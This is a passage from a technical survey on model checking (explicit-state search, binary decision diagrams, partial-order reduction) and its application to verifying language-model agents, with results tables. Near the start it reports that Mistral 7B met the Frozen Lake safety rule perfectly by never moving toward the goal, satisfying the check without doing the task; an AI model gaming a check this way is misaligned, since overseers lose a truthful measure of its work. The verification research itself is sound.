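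Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on three tasks. In Taxi, the model must reach a gas station before the fuel runs out. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a 4 × 4 grid with four holes, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In Stock Market, it buys, holds or sells shares and must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of the bad outcome, the number of reachable states and the total time in seconds.

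| Policy | Taxi | Frozen Lake | Stock Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6; 34 s) | 0.98 (17; 15,276 s) | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11; 13 s) | 0.97 (17; 13 s) | 0.15 (691; 678 s) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11; 7 s) | 0.96 (17; 3 s) | 0 (48; 10 s) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11; 21 s) | 0.96 (17; 14 s) | 0 (94; 133 s) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11; 5 s) | 0 (4; 0.5 s) | 0 (48; 8 s) |
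| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252; 5 s) | 0.18 (14; 0 s) | 0 (130; 0 s) |

The language models did worse overall than policies trained by reinforcement learning. Mistral got a perfect score on Frozen Lake without ever reaching the goal, because the rule only prohibits falling into the water. The goal is six moves from the start, and Mistral's policy reaches only four states. The reported four states and ten transitions are exactly what a policy would produce by answering "up" in every cell and sliding along the top edge.

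These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the probabilities are weak evidence about current models. The running times are more informative. Nearly all of the time was spent waiting for the language model. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, averaged 15 minutes per state on Frozen Lake.

The method works because the model has no memory of earlier moves. A move on Frozen Lake has up to three outcomes, so 20 moves can produce up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, histories, all ending in one of 17 states. The prompt mentions only the current state, so at most 17 prompts are needed to determine what the model does in every history. If the prompt also listed the earlier moves, each history would need its own prompt. The method also requires the model to give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. Gross and colleagues ensured this by fixing the random seeds,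 so their results hold for those seeds.

A follow-up, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), avoids asking a language model about every state. Instead, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi-K3.1-Pro writes the weights of a small neural network, and Storm checks the network's decisions. In all 18 runs on three environments, the first version of the network achieved the best probability possible for any policy. Six further runs had a more complex rule about fuel reserves, and all six ended with a network that satisfied it. In one of them, a round of corrections raised the network's agreement with known optimal actions to 98.4% but broke the safety rule, and feedback from Storm then led to a version that satisfied it again. These guarantees cover the small network, not the language model that wrote it.

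### Conversations that differ only in wording

Most agents need some memory of the conversation. A less drastic way to make states recur would be to treat conversations that differ only in wording as symmetric and explore only one from each group.

Rewording is an automorphism only if it preserves the transition relation. Whatever the model can do after one version, it must be able to do after the other, and with the same probability if the rule is about probabilities. For identical processes, this follows from the program text. A language model's construction doesn't ensure it, because different tokens generally lead to different probabilities for the next token. Even two copies of the same agent are not strictly interchangeable if their prompts call them "agent 1" and "agent 2".

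Paraphrases could still be nearly equivalent. Suppose merging them never changes the probability of any set of possible next steps by more than ε. The probability of a violation then changes by at most T·ε over T steps. With ε = 0.01 and 40 steps, the error could reach 0.4, so the merged model gives little information about rare violations. Measuring a small ε is also difficult. If one wording triggers a forbidden action 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 trials will miss it.

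*Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) is indirectly relevant here. It studied agents that help simulated customers with phone problems. Almost every conversation contained messages that the agent had never sent before. But when simple rules reduced each conversation to a few facts, such as what the problem is and which checks are left, new tasks almost never led to a new combination of facts. A controller that chose its moves from these facts, without any language model, solved 79% of the tasks.

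This suggests that wording matters little for choosing a good move in that setting, but it does not show that language models ignore wording. The controller ignores it by design, because it receives only the extracted facts, and one could enumerate its decisions as Gross and colleagues did. When the facts do not determine what to send, the model receives the full conversation, and the possible inputs again form a tree of histories. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, the controller removed about 98% of the model calls in phone support. It helped little with fixing bugs in the mathematics library SymPy, where most of the work is writing code.

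*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar idea with a language model still making the decisions. A program replaced the agent's history with a compact summary and updated it after each step. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two text-based test environments, agents often performed about as well as with the full history, though how much text they could do without varied widely by kind of task. This is good evidence that much of the history is unnecessary for finishing the task, but weaker evidence about safety, because an agent could finish just as many tasks with the summary and still break a rule more often.

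## Symbolic model checking: handling sets of states as formulas

Explicit-state search handles states one at a time, so the computation it needs grows with the number of states it visits, even with hashing and symmetry reduction. Symbolic model checking instead handles sets of states, storing each set as a Boolean formula.

Suppose a state consists of 100 bits, x₁ to x₁₀₀. The formula x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ is true in every state where the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, so it represents a set of 2⁹⁸ states, or about 3 × 10²⁹. If f and g are the formulas for two sets, f ∨ g represents their union and f ∧ g their intersection. The formula "false" represents the empty set. A checker can therefore work with sets too large to list by operating on their formulas.

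This works only if the formulas stay short and the checker can tell when two of them represent the same set. Ordinary formulas are hard to compare. For example, x ∨ (¬x ∧ y) and x ∨ y look different but are true in the same states. Every known method for comparing long formulas can take exponential time.

### Ordered binary decision diagrams

Randal Bryant introduced a better form for such formulas in 1986 and explained it in a survey, *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992). The form is based on a decision tree, in which each node tests one variable and has one branch for 0 and one for 1. The leaf at the end of a path gives the formula's value. In an ordered diagram, every path tests the variables in the same order.

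For (w ∧ x) ∨ (y ∧ z) and the order w, x, y, z, the tree has 15 tests and 16 leaves, seven of which are 1. Two rules reduce it without changing the formula:

- **Merge duplicates.** If two nodes test the same variable and their branches lead to the same places, keep one and redirect the arrows to it. Leaves with the same value merge too.
- **Remove useless tests.** If both branches of a node lead to the same place, delete the node and send its incoming arrows straight there.

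We can apply them from the bottom up:

1. The 16 leaves merge into one 0 and one 1.
2. Five of the eight z nodes are useless, because w, x and y have already settled the result. The other three are duplicates and merge into one.
3. The y node for w = x = 1 is useless, because the result is 1 either way. The other three y nodes merge into one.
4. The x node for w = 0 is useless, because w ∧ x is already false. The x node for w = 1 stays.

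Four tests remain:

| Test | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|
| w | y | x |
| x | y | leaf 1 |
| y | leaf 0 | z |
| z | leaf 0 | leaf 1 |

The reduced diagram is canonical, meaning that each Boolean function has exactly one for a given variable order. The proof is by induction on the number of variables. The diagram of a function without variables is one of the two leaves. Any other function f splits on its first variable into f₀, its value when the variable is 0, and f₁, its value when the variable is 1. By the induction hypothesis, each of these has exactly one diagram. If f₀ and f₁ are equal, a reduced diagram does not test the variable, so the diagram of f is the diagram of f₀. If they differ, the top node must test the variable, and its branches must lead to the diagrams of f₀ and f₁.

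Two formulas therefore stand for the same set exactly when they have the same diagram. If all diagrams share one table of nodes, the comparison takes constant time. The diagram of a formula that no state satisfies is the leaf 0.

To compute f ∧ g, the program splits both diagrams on the first variable, combines f₀ with g₀ and f₁ with g₁, and continues downwards. It stores the result for each pair of nodes it combines, so the work is at most proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes. A single operation on two small diagrams is therefore fast, but a long series of operations can still produce a huge diagram.

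### Computing all successors at once

The transition relation also becomes a formula, R(v, v′). It needs two copies of each variable: v for the values in the current state and v′ for those in the next. The image of a set S is the set of all states that the system can reach from S in one step:

Image(S)(v′) = ∃v [S(v) ∧ R(v, v′)]

The symbol ∃v means "for some values of the current variables". For a single bit b, ∃b f is the formula (f with b = 0) ∨ (f with b = 1), so the checker can compute it with ordinary diagram operations. It then renames v′ to v. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, use this operation as the core of a general algorithm for temporal logics. For a safety property, it works as follows:

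1. Let Z be the formula for the initial states.
2. Replace Z with Z ∨ Image(Z).
3. If the diagram of Z has changed, return to step 2.
4. If it has not changed, Z is the set of all reachable states. The rule holds if Z ∧ bad is false.

The loop stops at a fixed point, a set to which taking another image adds no new states. The loop is a breadth-first search that advances from all known states at once. If the checker keeps the set from each round, it can print a counterexample by starting at a bad state and finding a predecessor in each earlier set.

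A version of the lock without the waiting region is small enough to check by hand. It has three bits: c₁ and c₂ are 1 if the respective process is critical, and t is 1 if the lock is taken. Process 1 has two moves:

- Enter: ¬c₁ ∧ ¬t ∧ c₁′ ∧ t′ ∧ (c₂′ ↔ c₂)
- Leave: c₁ ∧ ¬c₁′ ∧ ¬t′ ∧ (c₂′ ↔ c₂)

The last part of each formula means that process 2 stays where it is. The formulas for process 2's moves are the same with the process numbers swapped, and R is the disjunction of all four formulas.

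The initial set is Z₀ = ¬c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ ∧ ¬t. In Z₀ ∧ R, both "leave" moves drop out because they require a critical process. This leaves

¬c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ ∧ ¬t ∧ t′ ∧ [(c₁′ ∧ ¬c₂′) ∨ (¬c₁′ ∧ c₂′)].

Quantifying over c₁, c₂ and t removes the first three terms. After renaming, the image is t ∧ [(c₁ ∧ ¬c₂) ∨ (¬c₁ ∧ c₂)], which means the lock is taken and exactly one process is critical. Z₁, the union of this set and Z₀, contains three states.

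The next round adds no new states. The "enter" moves need a free lock, so they start only from Z₀ and lead to states already in Z₁, while the "leave" moves lead back to Z₀. Z₂ equals Z₁, and the loop stops. Z₁ ∧ c₁ ∧ c₂ is false, so the two processes are never critical at the same time.

### From 17 billion states to 10¹²⁰

A formula saves nothing when there are only three states, but a short one also describes every reachable state of the full lock with n processes: either the lock is free and no process is critical, or the lock is taken and exactly one is. If each process has one bit for "critical" and one for "waiting", a diagram that tests the lock first and then each process's two bits in turn has 3n + 1 tests. For 30 processes, 91 tests represent 17 billion states, and for 100 processes, 301 tests represent about 6 × 10³¹. This reduction does not rely on the processes being interchangeable.

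Ken McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, thought of representing transition systems this way in the autumn of 1987, as Clarke and colleagues recall in the Turing lecture. The group used this representation to check examples with more than 10²⁰ states.

Burch and colleagues used simple processor pipelines as examples. Each reads two numbers from a set of four registers, combines them in an arithmetic unit and writes the result back. The checker verified, for example, that the target register receives the exclusive-or of the two sources after the correct number of clock cycles. With 12-bit registers, a pipeline has about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. The diagram for the transition relation grew only linearly with register width. For the 8-bit exclusive-or pipeline, it had 42,000 nodes, and the check took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time. Clarke reports that later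 refinements made it possible to check systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states.

The number of states in these records is a poor measure of difficulty, which depends instead on the size of the largest diagram built during the search and the number of rounds. Adding 67 bits that can take any value at any time multiplies the number of states by more than 10²⁰, but adds no nodes to the diagrams for the set of reachable states or the transition relation. The set of reachable states of an n-bit counter is the formula "true", which is a single leaf, but a search from zero adds only one state per round and so takes about 2ⁿ rounds. Burch and colleagues describe a way to reduce the number of rounds to about its logarithm by computing which states are reachable in two steps, then in four, and so on, but the diagrams for these relations are often too large to build.

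### When the diagrams explode

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the variable order. A comparator, for example, checks whether two n-bit numbers a and b are equal. If its diagram tests the bits in the order a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on, it only has to store one bit of a at a time, and it has 3n test nodes. If it tests all of a before any of b, it has to store the whole number, and it has 3·2ⁿ − 3 test nodes.

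| Bits per number | Alternating order | All of a first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 45 |
| 8 | 24 | 765 |
| 16 | 48 | 196,605 |
| 32 | 96 | about 13 billion |
| 64 | 192 | about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ |

A bad variable order increases memory use and running time but never makes the result wrong. Finding a good order is difficult, so practical tools rely on rules of thumb, many of them based on the circuit's layout.

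Bryant's survey gives a general reason why layout helps. The parts of a circuit can be arranged in a line so that every wire runs forward. If at most w wires cross any point on that line, and the circuit has n inputs and one output, then some order of the inputs gives a diagram with at most n·2ʷ nodes. For the top bit of an adder, w is 3, because little more than a carry bit has to pass from one position to the next. In lecture slides with the same title as the survey, Bryant counts 31 nodes for a 4-bit adder and 571 for a 64-bit one. The diagrams for the pipelines also stay small for this reason.

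Multiplication is different because every bit of one factor interacts with every bit of the other, and no order can keep all the interacting bits close together. Bryant proved in 1991 that the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs at least 2ⁿᐟ⁸ nodes under every order. *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing* (Woelfel, 2000) raised this bound to 2ⁿᐟ²/96. For 64-bit numbers, the older bound is 256 nodes and the newer one is about 45 million. A comparator with the same 128 input bits needs 192 nodes. Burch and colleagues expected a multiply instruction to quickly make their pipelines unmanageable.

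The multiplier has a compact description as an ordinary formula, but it is still hard to verify. Beame and Liew call it a notorious open problem to find a verification method that works for many multiplier designs and avoids exponential growth in the number of bits. Satisfiability solvers, which bounded model checking uses, work directly on ordinary formulas, so they don't need to build a diagram, but they can still take exponential time in the worst case.

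### The weights as a transition relation

A language model is also a circuit in this sense. Its weights are fixed, and its arithmetic uses numbers of limited precision. One could therefore write the model's computation as a Boolean formula, whose length would be roughly proportional to the number of arithmetic operations. For an agent, this formula would be the model's part of the transition relation.

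Since the model can normally produce any output, this formula is useful for checking whether some number stays within a limit for all contexts in a given set. For the booking agent, one could check whether the probability of a booking command stays below one in a million in every context where the user has not confirmed.

The number of rounds would be manageable, since the median run in *Interlock* had 40 tool calls. The size of the state is a much bigger problem. A context of 100,000 tokens at 17 bits per token is 1.7 million bits, while the 12-bit pipeline has only about as many states as 97 independent bits can represent.

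Language models lack a regularity that a compact diagram could exploit. This is a more serious problem than their size, because a long row of simple, similar parts can still have a compact diagram. Current language models are transformers, whose main component is the attention head. For each token, the head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token it can read, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. The query and the keys both depend on the text, so the head multiplies variables by variables. Because each query is multiplied with many keys, no variable order can keep all the multiplied variables close together.

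Bryant's bound for circuits doesn't help either. GPT-2 small (2019) passes 768 numbers per token from each block of layers to the next. At 16 bits each, that is 12,288 wires per token. With w this large, n·2ʷ far exceeds the number of possible short prompts. This doesn't rule out a small diagram, but the model lacks the property that keeps diagrams of adders and pipelines small, which is having few wires between parts.

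Switching to another representation does not remove the difficulty. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies how far the output of a single head can move when its input vectors vary within given limits. If each coordinate can vary within its own interval, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens. The hardness comes from multiplying a varying query with the keys, not from the softmax. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case takes polynomial time to find. The same is true for any query if each token can only be replaced by tokens from a given list, which is closer to rewording a prompt. These results are for one head, while GPT-2 small has 144 heads.

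### Proofs about small transformers

Verifiers for transformers therefore usually compute an over-approximation. They start with a set of inputs, such as all vectors within a distance ε of a word's vector, and compute upper and lower bounds for every activation, layer by layer. If the bounds on the output satisfy the rule, the network satisfies it for all of those inputs. If they do not, the network may still satisfy the rule, because the bounds may be too loose.

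Products are a major source of looseness in the bounds. Suppose a query entry q lies between 0 and 2 and a key entry k lies between 1 and 3. Then q·k is at most 3q, and it is also at most q + 2k − 2. At q = 2 and k = 1, the product is 2, and the two bounds are 6 and 2. At q = 0 and k = 3, the product is 0, and the bounds are 0 and 4. An earlier verifier always used the first bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a weighted average of both and searches for the best weight for each product. Every such average is a valid upper bound, so the method remains sound.

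They tested it on models that classify reviews as positive or negative. These had one, two, three or six layers, except TinyBERT, which has four. They tried to verify that the verdict would not change when one word's vector moved by up to ε. For the six-layer models, the largest ε they could verify was up to 3.6 times the earlier method's. On one of the two datasets, finding it took an average of 974 seconds per task, compared with 11 for the earlier method. The standard models used a simplified normalization that leaves out the variance. Liu and colleagues describe the verification of transformers as still "at a very early stage".

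The softmax is easier to handle. If we know only an interval for each score, the worst case lies at a corner, where every score is at one end of its interval. There are 2ⁿ corners for n scores, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove in *Vertex-Softmax* that only about n need checking after sorting. They used this to certify small attention models that classify images from standard datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

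Ataei made the tightest of these measurements for language models, on single attention heads of GPT-2 small. Ataei used five prompts of about 20 tokens and let every token's vector move by a small fraction of its length. The table shows how much each method typically overestimated the worst case, as a share of the range over which the output could move. CROWN is a standard method that propagates linear bounds.

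| Size of the change | Ataei's method | CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.2% | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 63.6% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 217% |

Ataei's method took a median of 22 seconds for each head, prompt and position, while CROWN took about a hundredth of a second. Replacing a word usually moves its vector by much more than 1%, so even the better method covers only changes too small to represent a different prompt. Errors also grow with depth. When Ataei followed the effect of one block into a head of the next, CROWN overestimated the nonlinear part of the effect by a factor of roughly 100. Obtaining tight bounds through many layers remains an open problem.

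### Certifying a described set of prompts

For an agent, the relevant set would contain different texts with the same meaning, such as all the ways a user might decline a booking. A ball around one sentence's vectors describes such a set badly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses more flexible shapes that can follow a set of paraphrases. It proves statements about what the parts of a model do for every input inside the shape, for example that an attention head always gives the most weight to the same token. In a test on BERT-tiny with three sets of five paraphrases each, these shapes revealed differences between heads that balls could not. The method is sound, but it works at the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, and proving how a head behaves does not establish what an agent will do.

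Work on larger models generally does not use symbolic sets. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing formal verification techniques as not readily applicable to such models and instead derives formal bounds on the probability of a harmful output.

One can also describe the set of prompts exactly and check only a sample of it. *Lumos* (2025) is a programming language for this. The user describes a large collection of prompts as a graph, and the program assembles random prompts from parts of the graph. A statistical method then bounds how often the model breaks the rule on prompts from this distribution.

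*BEAVER* (2025) combines such sampling with a stronger check of each prompt, computing guaranteed bounds on the probability that the model's output breaks a rule. The result for the whole distribution of prompts is still a statistical estimate, because only a sample is checked. In one test, a prompt counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of outputting an email address from the leaked Enron data. The intervals for the share of risky prompts overlapped across all the models tested, so the test could not establish that any model leaked less than another.

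## Partial-order reduction: exploring one order of independent actions

Symbolic model checking calculates with whole sets of states. Partial-order reduction goes back to visiting states one at a time, but skips many of them. It is meant for systems with several processes, where many states exist only because the processes can take their steps in different orders. If two steps do not affect each other, the system ends up in the same state whichever comes first, so the checker needs to try only one order.

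### When two actions are independent

An action here is one step of one process, such as "process 1 starts waiting". Flanagan and Godefroid (2005), in *Dynamic partial-order reduction for model checking software*, call two actions independent if two conditions hold in every state:

- Performing one of them neither enables nor disables the other.
- If both are possible, both orders lead to the same state.

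In the two-process lock, "process 1 starts waiting" and "process 2 starts waiting" are independent, because both orders lead from state 0 to state 3. Once both are waiting, "process 1 enters" and "process 2 enters" are dependent, because whichever process enters first takes the lock and disables the other's move. Two reads of the same variable are independent, and so are writes to different variables. Two writes to the same variable are dependent, because the later one determines the variable's final value.

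Suppose ten processes have one step each and all ten steps are independent. The steps can occur in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, all of which end in the same state. A state records which processes have moved, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A search that always moves the lowest-numbered remaining process follows a single order and visits 11 states, the initial state and one after each step. With three steps per process, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and a single order visits 31.

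Whether one order is enough also depends on the rule being checked. If the rule is that no step crashes, 11 states are enough, as long as no step affects whether another one crashes. But if the rule is "process 2 never moves before process 1", the search would report that it holds, although half of all orders break it.

### Choosing which actions to postpone

The checker has to decide in each state which actions to explore now and which to leave for later, because generating all the orders and then discarding duplicates would save nothing. Researchers developed three related ways of making this choice in the early 1990s: Antti Valmari's stubborn sets, Patrice Godefroid's persistent sets and Doron Peled's ample sets.

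A set T of actions that are possible in a state s is persistent if nothing the system can do from s without using T interacts with any action in T. The search then explores only the actions in T. It still finds every deadlock, meaning a state in which no action is possible. To see why, take any run from s to a deadlock:

1. The run must contain an action from T. Otherwise nothing would have disabled the actions in T, and they would still be possible at the end.
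2. Let t be the first such action. All the actions before it are independent of t.
3. We can therefore swap t with each of them in turn until it comes first. The run still ends in the same deadlock.
4. The search explores t, and the same argument applies to the next state.

If the state graph has no loops, the search also visits every local state that any process can reach, as Flanagan and Godefroid note. It therefore finds every failed assertion inside a process.

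Stubborn sets don't use a list of independent pairs. Their definition directly requires that if an action in the set can follow a sequence of outside actions, it can also come before them with the same result, which is the property step 3 uses. At least one action in the set must also stay possible whatever outside actions are taken. These requirements are slightly weaker than those for ample sets, so stubborn sets can be smaller.

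Ample sets also work for temporal-logic rules and for systems with loops. They have to meet four conditions:

1. The set is empty only if no action is possible. Otherwise, the search would stop where the system can continue.
2. On every run from the state, an action that depends on an ample action can occur only after some ample action has occurred. This allows an ample action to move to the front, as in the proof above.
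3. Unless the set contains every possible action, its actions change no fact that the rule mentions. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give the reason: inserting an independent action of this kind at the start of an infinite run yields an equivalent run. "Process 2 never moves before process 1" mentions the moves themselves, so this condition forbids the reduction to 11 states.
4. If an action is possible in some state on a loop of the reduced graph, then at least one state on that loop has it in its ample set.

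The fourth condition prevents the search from postponing an action forever. Suppose process 1 keeps switching a light on and off, while process 2 has a single step, which leads to a bad state. The light is irrelevant to the rule, and the two processes are independent. A search that meets only the first three conditions may explore just "switch on" in the first state and just "switch off" in the second, postponing process 2's step both times. Switching off leads back to the first state, which the search has already visited, so it stops without exploring process 2's step and reports that the system is safe.

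A simple remedy is to explore every possible action in at least one state on each loop. Proving that this is enough is an exercise in MPRI's *Introduction to Verification* (2011), from a Paris master's programme. A depth-first search detects a loop when an arrow leads back to a state on the stack, but a breadth-first search has no such stack. *Combining Software and Hardware Verification Techniques* describes an earlier solution that treats every arrow to a state on the same or an earlier level as if it closed a loop. This is safe but sometimes unnecessary, so the paper proposes deriving suitable conditions from the program before the search starts.

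In the lock example, "starts waiting" is independent of everything the other processes do and irrelevant to mutual exclusion, so it can be an ample set by itself. The search lets the processes start waiting in a single order and tries each one's entry only when all of them are waiting. The process that entered then leaves and starts waiting again. Every loop passes through the state in which all processes wait, where the search explores every possible action, so the fourth condition holds. The search visits 3n states for n processes. That is six states instead of eight for two processes, and 90 instead of 17 billion for 30 processes.

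Few systems shrink this much. According to Strejček's lecture slides, *Partial Order Reduction*, the reduced system is 3% to 99% of the original size. The technique works best for asynchronous systems, whose parts move at their own pace. It does not work for rules that use temporal logic's "in the next state" operator, because such rules can depend on the exact number of steps.

### Finding conflicts while the program runs

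The choice of a persistent set depends on what each process might do later. Early checkers worked this out from the program text, which often can't be done precisely. In an example by Flanagan and Godefroid, several threads, which are processes that share memory, insert messages into a table with 128 slots, and the slot depends on the message. An analysis of the text has to assume that any two insertions may hit the same slot, so the checker tries every order.

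Dynamic partial-order reduction runs the program first and looks for conflicts in what happened:

1. Run the program to the end in any order, and record what each step reads and writes.
2. For each step, find the latest conflicting step by another process that did not have to come first.
3. At the state just before that earlier step, note that the search must also try the other process.
4. Return to these states, run the alternatives and repeat until there are none left.

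Suppose process 1 executes x = 1 and then x = 2, while process 2 executes y = 1 and then x = 3. There are six possible orders. The first run might be x = 1, x = 2, y = 1, x = 3. Since x = 3 conflicts with x = 2, the checker goes back to just before x = 2 and runs process 2 first, which gives x = 1, y = 1, x = 3, x = 2. Now x = 3 conflicts with x = 1, and reversing this pair gives y = 1, x = 3, x = 1, x = 2. These three runs are enough, because each of the other three orders differs from one of them only in when y = 1 happens.

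The technique is named after the relation behind step 2. One step precedes another if it came earlier and the two are dependent, or if a chain of such pairs links them. This relation is a partial order because it leaves some pairs unordered. Runs with the same partial order form an equivalence class, and the checker needs one run from each class.

In the table example, each thread inserted four messages. With up to 11 threads, no two insertions hit the same slot, so a single run was enough. The same was true of a second example, based on a file system, with up to 13 threads. Both programs illustrate the weakness of analysing program text, so they are best cases for the method.

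The 2005 algorithm covers every class of equivalent runs but can do redundant work, so checkers usually combine it with sleep sets. After exploring everything that starts with a step of process p, the checker adds p to the sleep set and doesn't run it again until another process takes a step that depends on p's. This prevents the checker from completing two equivalent runs, but it may still start a run that it has to abandon because every process that could move is in the sleep set.

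*Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (Abdulla, Aronis and colleagues, 2014) presented the first algorithm that provably explores exactly one run per class and never gets stuck. The algorithm replaces persistent sets with source sets, which are often smaller. It also stores the whole sequence of steps needed to reverse a conflict, where earlier algorithms stored only which process should go first. The table gives the number of runs each algorithm started, with the time in brackets.

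| Program | 2005 algorithm with sleep sets | Optimal algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Shared table, 15 threads | 341,832 (56 min) | 4,096 (52 s) |
| One writer, 13 readers | 797,162 (86 min) | 8,192 (86 s) |
| Dialyzer, a code analyser | 12,436 (15 min) | 3,600 (6 min) |
| Rush Hour puzzle solver | 793,375 (145 min) | 528,984 (106 min) |

The gains were much smaller on real programs (the last two rows) than on the small test programs. Even an optimal algorithm can face exponential growth. Each of the 13 readers can read the shared variable before or after the write, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 classes.

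### Larger classes and slower checks

Newer algorithms reduce the number of classes by treating more runs as equivalent. Reads-from equivalence puts two runs in the same class if every read gets its value from the same write, even if the writes happen in a different order. This is enough to check assertions inside threads, because what a thread does depends only on what it reads. If n threads write to a variable that no thread reads, the standard equivalence has n! classes and reads-from equivalence has one. If each thread instead inserts an item into a list protected by a lock, it first reads the head of the list, so both equivalences have n! classes.

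Larger classes take more computation to explore, because the checker has to decide whether any order of the writes fits a given assignment of writes to reads, which is NP-complete in general. *Quantifying the Advantage of Coarser DPOR* (Zhang, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) studies when larger classes still save time overall. If a reads-from class takes h times as long to explore as a standard one, the number of classes has to fall by more than a factor of h. Computing the reduction exactly is intractable in general, so the paper estimates it by sampling runs.

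Of two existing checkers compared on 34 program configurations, the reads-from checker was faster on 14 and the standard one on 20. With 11 threads that only write, the reads-from checker took a hundredth of a second and the standard one took 26 minutes. On a version of Treiber's stack, a lock-free data structure, both had the same number of classes to explore, but the reads-from checker took almost eight times as long. After measuring each checker's speed for up to a minute and sampling for another minute, the method picked the faster checker in 338 of 340 trials.

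*GPUMC* (2025) extended dynamic reduction to programs for graphics processors, whose memory allows more orderings, and found errors that an existing bounded checker missed.

Commutation also simplifies proofs, even if it holds in only one direction, meaning that every outcome of "a, then b" is also possible with "b, then a". A programmer can then propose a simpler program in which, for example, no other thread interrupts a certain block, and prove the rule for that program. *On the Complexity of Checking Soundness of Natural Reductions* (Enea, Farzan and Klumpp, 2026) shows that checking whether the simpler program covers all of the original's behaviour takes polynomial time if the threads do not synchronize, but is coNP-hard if they use locks. *Reduction for Structured Concurrent Programs* (Gangamreddypalli, Enea and Qadeer, 2026) uses one-way commutation to replace parallel calls with sequential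 ones in proofs.

### Tool calls by a single agent

Partial-order reduction in its usual form has nothing to remove for an agent that makes one tool call at a time. It removes branching that comes from scheduling several processes, and such an agent is a single process whose runs branch because of sampled tokens, user input and tool results.

The booking agent can search for flights and read the calendar in either order, but the two orders can't be merged. They produce different contexts, so the second condition for independence fails. The first call can also affect whether the second one happens. If the calendar shows that the trip is off, the model is much less likely to search for flights.

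The calls commute if the checker leaves the context out of the state. It can do this if the rule concerns only the environment and the check allows the model to take any permitted action at any time. This over-approximates the agent's behavior, so a verdict of "safe" also holds for the real agent. In the earlier example of ten read-only sources, the 9,864,101 different contexts then all correspond to one state. However, such a check tests only the scaffold, not the model.

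Some rules about the environment still depend on history. Checking that an agent never emails outsiders after reading a confidential file requires adding a bit to the state that records whether the agent has read the file. Reading that file and sending an email are then dependent, but reading other files remains independent of both.

The checker also has to know which calls commute in the environment. *TraceAegis* (2025), a system for detecting unusual agent behaviour, sorts tools into levels and assumes that the order of tools on the same level does not matter. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) infers from past runs which actions must precede others. These methods may be good enough for spotting anomalies or speeding up routine work, but neither is sound for verification, because two calls that never interfered in the past may interfere in the future.

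*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests for interference each time. It predicts the agent's next calls and runs them early in isolated copies of the environment. It traces what each call depends on and changes, and commits the results in the original order only after validating them. This made the agent 1.31 times as fast on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The same kind of tracing could detect the conflicts that dynamic partial-order reduction relies on.

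### Several calls in one message

Some models issue several tool calls in one message, and the scaffold may run them at the same time. If the calls are independent in the environment and the scaffold always returns the results in the order the model wrote the calls, the context is the same whichever call finishes first. Five such calls can finish in 5! = 120 orders, but a checker needs to explore only one.

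If the calls are dependent, however, returning the results in a fixed order hides the problem. Khan (2026) demonstrated this in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* with ToolNode, a standard component of the agent framework LangGraph. ToolNode starts all the calls in a message together and returns their results in the order of the calls, but each call takes effect when it finishes. Khan gave three models five tools for creating a database, setting it up in several steps and then switching on live traffic. Some runs sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet.

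| Model | Trials | Several calls in one message | Effects out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

In all 33 messages with several calls, the conversation history listed the results in the intended order, so nobody could have spotted the error by reading it. When Khan made the scaffold wait for each call to finish before starting the next, the effects were in order all 33 times. The calls came from real models, but the tools' effects and delays were simulated, and nothing went out of order when the delays were equal. The experiment therefore proves that the flaw exists but gives little evidence of how often it causes harm in practice.

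### Several agents

If two agents exchange no messages and access no common data, every step of one commutes with every step of the other. Either order leaves the same state, including the agents' contexts, because each result enters only one agent's context. Two runs of 40 tool calls each can interleave in about 10²³ ways, but a checker has to explore only one of them. It still has to consider every trajectory that each agent could follow on its own.

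Shared data makes steps dependent. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 budget from which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000. If a central program refuses any payment that would exceed the budget, whichever payment goes first blocks the other, so a checker has to try both orders. Without such a program, the payments are independent and both orders overspend, so checking one order is enough to find the violation.

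Agents are especially prone to conflicts because they take a long time to act on what they read. Khan describes an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and starts writing a booking request. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the old date. Khan calls this stale generation and specifies it and three other anomalies in TLA⁺, a language for describing concurrent systems. The model checker TLC found a counterexample with two agents and one shared value.

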